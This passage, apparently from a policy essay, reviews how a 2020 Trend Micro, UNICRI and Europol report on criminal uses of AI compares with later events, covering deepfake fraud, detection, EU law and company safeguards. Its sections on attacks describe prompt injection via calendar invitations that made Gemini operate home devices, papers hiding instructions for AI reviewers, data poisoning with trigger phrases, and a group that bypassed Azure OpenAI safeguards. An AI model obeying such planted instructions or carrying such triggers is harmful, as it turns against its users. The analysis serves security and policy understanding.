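| Illicit markets | Forum sellers offered deepfakes at modest prices | More tools and services, many of them cheap or free | Widespread |

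"Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence" raised the possibility that faked videos of bribery or war crimes could cause unrest, perhaps on the day before an election. Propagandists did take up AI, which makes fakes easy to produce, but it is still hard to get people to see and believe them. Only around 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own services found little evidence that people shared the material widely.

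"Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence" forecast securities fraud in which criminals would move a company's share price with a fake video of its chief executive, for example announcing a merger. The FBI describes a simpler fraud, in which a faked executive or celebrity recommends an investment and the victim sends money directly to the criminal, who does not need to use the stock market or time a trade. None of the report's seven scenarios mentions this kind of fraud, although AI-linked investment fraud is by far the largest item in the FBI's figures.

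The scenarios also leave out fake job applicants. The FBI says people have used altered voices, and possibly deepfakes, in online interviews, generally to gain access to the employer's computer network. Victims reported losing almost $13 million to employment scams involving AI, but the access may be worth more to the criminals than the money.

The forecast about children was broadly right, but it left out children as offenders. Sancho and his co-authors expected adults to use faked identities for grooming and faked sexual images for blackmail. Schools have since reported pupils using "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, on their classmates. The FBI linked only 214 complaints about crimes against children to AI in 2025, but schools and parents can report such cases elsewhere, so this figure is a poor measure of how common they are.

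The oddest scenario was cryptojacking, which means secretly using someone else's computer to produce cryptocurrency. Researchers had found a website for deepfake hobbyists that did this to its visitors, who tended to own powerful computers. The deepfakes served only to attract visitors, and a criminal could have attracted the same people with video games, so we learn little about deepfakes from the scenario.

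An illicit market for deepfakes was the safest scenario to predict, since sellers were already in business. Trend Micro later described several new products, including DeepNude Pro, whose seller claimed it could remove the clothes from a picture of anyone. But as with criminal chatbots, much of the useful technology came from outside the underground market, and criminals who can use a free or cheap legal tool have little reason to pay a specialist.

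### Spotting a fake and checking the caller

The report's countermeasures included training people to recognise deepfakes by strange shadows, irregular blinking and lips that do not match the speech, although the authors accepted that human inspection could not cope with large volumes. Such clues also disappear as deepfakes change. In 2018, American researchers found that deepfake faces did not blink normally, because the software had learned from photographs in which most people had their eyes open. Deepfakes that blinked appeared soon after the finding was published. The FBI now mentions job interviews in which coughs and sneezes do not match the picture, but that clue will probably not last either.

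Recent experiments suggest that people should not rely on their own judgement to identify deepfakes. Participants often did no better than chance, and in one study listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Audio-only fakes, such as a faked distress call, seem to be harder to detect than fakes that combine video, sound and text.

Warnings help a little. In one experiment, labels on AI-generated videos raised the rate of correct identification from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people were still fooled. Awareness campaigns, which try to make people suspicious, have a similar limit. Arup's employee was suspicious, but that did not give him a reliable way to find out the truth.

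Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had more hope for detection software, which learns the patterns that deepfake programs leave behind. They warned that forgers would adapt and that detectors worked best on celebrities, whose pictures made up much of the training data. The warning was justified, as detection tools perform about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the standard collections researchers use to test them. A detector can still help a bank or social media company that examines many files and can combine the result with other evidence, but it is much less useful to somebody answering the telephone.

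Proof-of-origin methods instead try to establish that a recording is genuine. "Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence" describes a version in which software computes a short digital fingerprint of a video and stores it in a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Anyone can later check whether the file still matches the fingerprint. In newer systems, cameras attach digital signatures to their pictures, or AI programs hide watermarks in what they generate. Skilled people can remove watermarks, and someone who runs an open-weight model may be able to avoid adding them.

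Signatures on genuine material are more promising for news and court evidence, where a publisher or lawyer can be expected to provide them. They would have done little to protect the energy firm or Arup, because people do not expect phone calls or video meetings to be signed.

For calls, the report recommended hanging up and calling back, a method it described as archaic but effective except against sophisticated groups that can reroute telephone calls. Unlike all the other methods, this one does not depend on the quality of the fake. Even if a criminal perfectly clones a finance chief's voice, an employee who calls back on the number in the company directory will reach the real finance chief.

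The cases support this advice, although nobody appears to have measured how often people follow it. Arup's employee discovered the fraud when he raised the payments with headquarters, Dezeen reported. The person who received the fake Europol recording discovered that fraud by phoning Europol. Both contacted the real organisation too late to prevent the loss. The word "confidential" in the message to Arup's employee probably helped delay his contact with headquarters, and a junior employee may hesitate to question a senior manager anyway. A company can remove this hesitation by requiring a call back for every large transfer, whoever requests it.

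A bank cannot rely on calling back for a know-your-customer (KYC) check, because it has no trusted number for someone who is not yet a customer. For these checks, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol advised banks to examine the source of the video as well as the video itself. If one internet address sends identity files with several different faces, the bank has reason to be suspicious even when each face looks real.

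## What the report recommended and what was done

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol put their recommendations under five headings:

- AI for good: use AI to fight crime, and exchange good practice at international conferences.
- Further research: keep assessing how criminals might use AI, and rank the threats.
- Secure AI design: build security and privacy into AI systems from the start, and agree on technical standards.
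- Policy: write laws that do not depend on a particular technology, and put police use of AI under effective oversight.
- Outreach: form partnerships between public bodies and companies, teach people about AI threats, and train those who investigate them.

The recommendations are so general that few readers would object to them, which is a weakness. Most start with a verb like "promote" or "enhance", and the authors did not say who should act, by when, or how anyone could tell whether the action had worked. They illustrated the advice with eight existing projects. They ran or helped to run four of these, including a Trend Micro web series. Much of what happened later was therefore already under way in 2020 and can rarely be credited to the report.

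The advice on secure design, police capacity, cooperation with companies and the wording of laws is specific enough to compare with later events.

### Attacks on AI systems

Security-by-design means building protection against attack into a system from the start. The need for it depends on how often criminals attack AI systems, and most of the attacks the 2020 report forecast are still rare outside demonstrations.

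Sancho and his co-authors expected malware to tamper with AI models on victims' machines. A model consists of huge tables of numbers, so a malicious change would look much like an ordinary update. The 2020 report recommended checking models against a checksum, a short fingerprint of the approved version. Criminals have mostly used model files in a simpler way, by including ordinary code that runs when somebody loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A checksum would catch a model altered after its release, but not one that was malicious from the beginning.

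Sancho and his co-authors also warned about poisoned data. An attacker who controls some sensors can send false readings, and if this works a few times, the owner may retrain the model on those readings and make the error permanent. Later research supported the idea that a small amount of bad data is enough. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This was another demonstration, and it is hard to see how a criminal could profit from that effect.

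The report's evidence on cars came from artists and field tests. James Bridle drew a ring of road markings in salt that a self-driving car could enter but not legally leave. In another test, a piece of tape on a 35 mph sign made a car's software read it as 85 mph 58% of the time. The report described a scenario in which criminals delay the police during a bank robbery by trapping cars or ordering dozens of taxis to one place. The nearest real events were political. In September 2022 hackers sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one Moscow avenue, causing a traffic jam, and in 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

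There is little sign of the predicted "drone pirates" hijacking delivery drones for their parcels. Armies in Ukraine routinely jam or fake drones' navigation signals, but that is warfare and does not depend on a weakness in AI.

The forecast about trading systems came closer to what happened. The authors thought the data scientists who build a bank's trading models could exploit them almost undetected, because nobody else understands how they work. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma with secretly changing its models. They allege he did it to increase his pay, whereas the 2020 report described a scientist who trades ahead of his employer. The US financial regulator, the SEC, found that Two Sigma had known about the weakness in its controls since 2019 and did not fix it until 2023. Better design would have helped, although the fix was an ordinary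 restriction on who could change a file.

### Prompt injection

The 2020 report's forecasts did not include prompt injection, which has become the main security problem of AI assistants. In this attack, an attacker takes control of an assistant by hiding instructions in a document, email or web page that it reads. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, almost two years after the report.

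In the report's closest equivalent to prompt injection, a criminal takes over an internet-connected loudspeaker and plays a command to a nearby assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, perhaps at a pitch that people cannot hear. The weakness is similar, since the assistant obeys a command without checking who gave it. But the attacker has to get a sound into the room, while prompt injection may require only an email. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol discussed GPT-3 at length as a tool for criminals but never considered that criminals might attack a product built on such a model.

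Sancho and his co-authors were right to worry about smart homes. In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations that could make Google's Gemini assistant switch on the boiler or open the shutters when a user asked about the day's appointments. The more an assistant is able to do, the more damage such an attack can cause. Ciancaglini, Gariuolo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Assistants in the Future* that digital assistants have more power to act than chatbots and connect to several other systems.

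People have used prompt injection outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. There is less evidence that criminals have made money this way, and TrendAI's *How Digital Assistants Change Social Engineering* still describes what attackers "could" do with somebody's assistant.

Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. This limits what security-by-design can achieve, but developers can still reduce the harm, for instance by having the assistant ask its user before it sends money or deletes files.

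### Standards and the EU's cybersecurity duty

The 2020 report recommended technical standards on AI security and gave the example of a group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which had started work in 2019. In November 2023, the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, led the writing of guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover data poisoning and prompt injection. ETSI published its baseline security requirements in 2025, with 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal.

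Both standards are voluntary, and nobody appears to have measured whether companies that follow them suffer fewer successful attacks.

The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, to protect them against poisoned data, tampered models and misleading inputs. This is close to what the 2020 report recommended. However, in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The delay covers stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028.

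The official reason was to have standards and other support ready first, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator, the IDPC. That is a reasonable aim, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. But legislators dropped a mechanism that would have linked the start dates to the standards. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the deadlines will therefore apply even if the standards are late.

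Even then, seven years after the report recommended secure design, the duty will not cover most of the targets in the 2020 scenarios. Cars and drones come mainly under separate EU safety laws, trading systems are not on the Act's high-risk list, and an assistant that reads someone's email will not usually count as high-risk either.

### Police skills and oversight

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol wanted the police to use AI and to learn how to investigate its misuse. UNICRI and Europol later did some of this work. UNICRI and Interpol published a *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It contains principles, a plan for introducing AI, and questionnaires that help forces assess the risks and their own readiness. Europol published a report on language models in March 2023, after workshops with its own experts, and a longer one on AI in policing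 in 2024. UNICRI and Interpol were already holding meetings on the subject before the 2020 report, so they might well have written the toolkit without the report.

In *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute concluded that British police were not adequately equipped to deal with AI-enabled crime, and recommended a dedicated taskforce in the National Crime Agency. Police use of AI has also caused problems. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that his force's case for keeping Israeli football fans away from a match had included a fixture that never took place. The error came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. This one case doesn't show how skilled police are in general, but officers could have checked whether the match took place without any special training in AI.

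The American clearing house for reports of child abuse material received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026). Somebody has to sort through these reports, even though they are not confirmed cases. Ciancaglini and Sancho warn that fake images make it harder for investigators to find the real children who need rescuing.

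Claims about the total harm from AI-enabled cybercrime need more caution. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, reported that Interpol blamed AI for a surge in cybercrime and a doubling of losses. The FBI linked only about 2% of its 2025 complaints to AI. Geography is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two organisations are probably counting different things.

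Sancho and his co-authors also asked for ethical guidelines and "effective oversight" of police AI. They acknowledged that government use of facial recognition could threaten privacy and human rights, citing Moscow's camera network as an example. But they wanted less "politically loaded rhetoric" about AI in security work. They also wanted public debates "in order to generate public consent", which would be a weak check on the police if the organisers had already decided that the public should consent.

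Opponents of police facial recognition object that it scans large numbers of people who are not suspects, and that a false match can put an innocent person in jail. This had already happened when the report came out. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter.

Europe has acted on some of these objections. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. But the postponement to December 2027 also applies to high-risk police systems. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, criticises the same amendment for weakening the Act's provisions on fundamental-rights oversight and AI literacy. The 2020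 report recommended both, so EU policy has recently moved away from its advice on these points.

### Operations with companies

The case for public-private partnerships is that a technology company can identify and shut down accounts that criminals use, but only the police can arrest anyone.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others. Some of the buyers made fake sexual images of celebrities. A court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer them to the police. The civil suit disrupted this group, but the trade continued, and illegal resellers were among the suppliers behind the attacks of autumn 2026.

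An operation against RaccoonO365 went further. This service rented out kits for stealing Microsoft passwords and had begun to advertise an AI feature. In September 2025 Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare took down 338 of its websites, and in December Nigerian police, working with Microsoft and the FBI, announced the arrest of its alleged developer. The arrest probably mattered more, because a seller can replace a website in a few days. However, AI was a small part of the business, and Microsoft had used the same methods against other criminals for years. Such cooperation can work in individual cases, but two cases are too few to show that it has reduced AI crime overall.

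### General laws and the ban on nudification apps

Sancho and his co-authors advised governments to make their rules "technology-agnostic", so that legislators would not have to replace them whenever the technology changed. Their survey of deepfake rules includes a good example of why. Facebook banned deepfake videos in January 2020, but the ban did not cover a similarly deceptive video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, which somebody had slowed down to make her seem drunk, because the forger had not used AI.

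Legislators in the United States followed the principle in the Take It Down Act of 2025, though they may not have known of the report. The Act makes it a crime to publish realistic fake sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images were made with AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means".

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical changes, and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. A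 user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

The ban departs from the 2020 advice by covering only AI, but with good reason. A general law against fake sexual images punishes the people who make or publish them, whom the police have to find one at a time. One nudification app can serve thousands of these people, so targeting the supplier as well makes sense. The condition about foreseeable outcomes also extends the ban to general image generators, and it should still apply if the way they work changes. This condition amounts to a security-by-design duty. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards that providers need.

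Before the EU adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that it could make developers of open-source AI liable for other people's use of their systems, even if the developers had taken reasonable precautions. The final conditions partly address this objection by exempting providers with adequate safeguards. They don't specify how difficult it must be to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model for the removal to count as a "significant" change. EDRi accepts that the harm is real but objects that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure and that companies in the EU can still export the systems it prohibits.

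It is too early to say whether the ban works. On 3 December, one day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). This may work better than pursuing small foreign companies, because an app removed from the app stores loses many of its customers. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

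The 2020 advice therefore suits criminal law better than product regulation. A fraud or a fake nude does the same harm whatever tool the offender used, so a criminal law doesn't need to name the tool, but product rules have to specify which tools they cover.

### What AI companies should do

The 2020 recommendations hardly mentioned the companies that make AI models. In January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that anyone at a major AI company who still saw criminal use as "edge cases rather than core product risk" was under an illusion. They said companies should treat it as a "primary, not incidental, use case" and design their products accordingly.

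The two researchers gave no figures on how much AI use is criminal, so "primary" is unsupported and probably an exaggeration, but their demand doesn't depend on that word. A car maker takes faulty brakes seriously even if they affect one car in ten thousand, because the harm is serious and the company is in the best position to prevent it. Criminals benefit mainly from the money that companies spend on making models more capable, and safety work is the reason they have to look for jailbreaks. The researchers therefore had it backwards when they complained that criminals benefit within weeks from every dollar that companies spend on safety research.

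Companies already do part of what the two researchers want. They train models to refuse criminal requests, run software to detect misuse, close accounts, and publish some of the cases they find. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, according to Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026). Such reports help other companies and the police recognise similar schemes, but they cover only misuse that a company has detected, and in this case the consultant had already built the system.

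A company that treated crime as a core product risk would test how much a new model could help fraudsters and hackers as thoroughly as it tests the model's coding ability, and would delay the release if the safeguards failed. Outsiders would also need to see the results, since a company under pressure to sell a model is a poor judge of its own tests.

The work before release matters most for open-weight models, because their makers cannot withdraw access or repair the safeguards afterwards.
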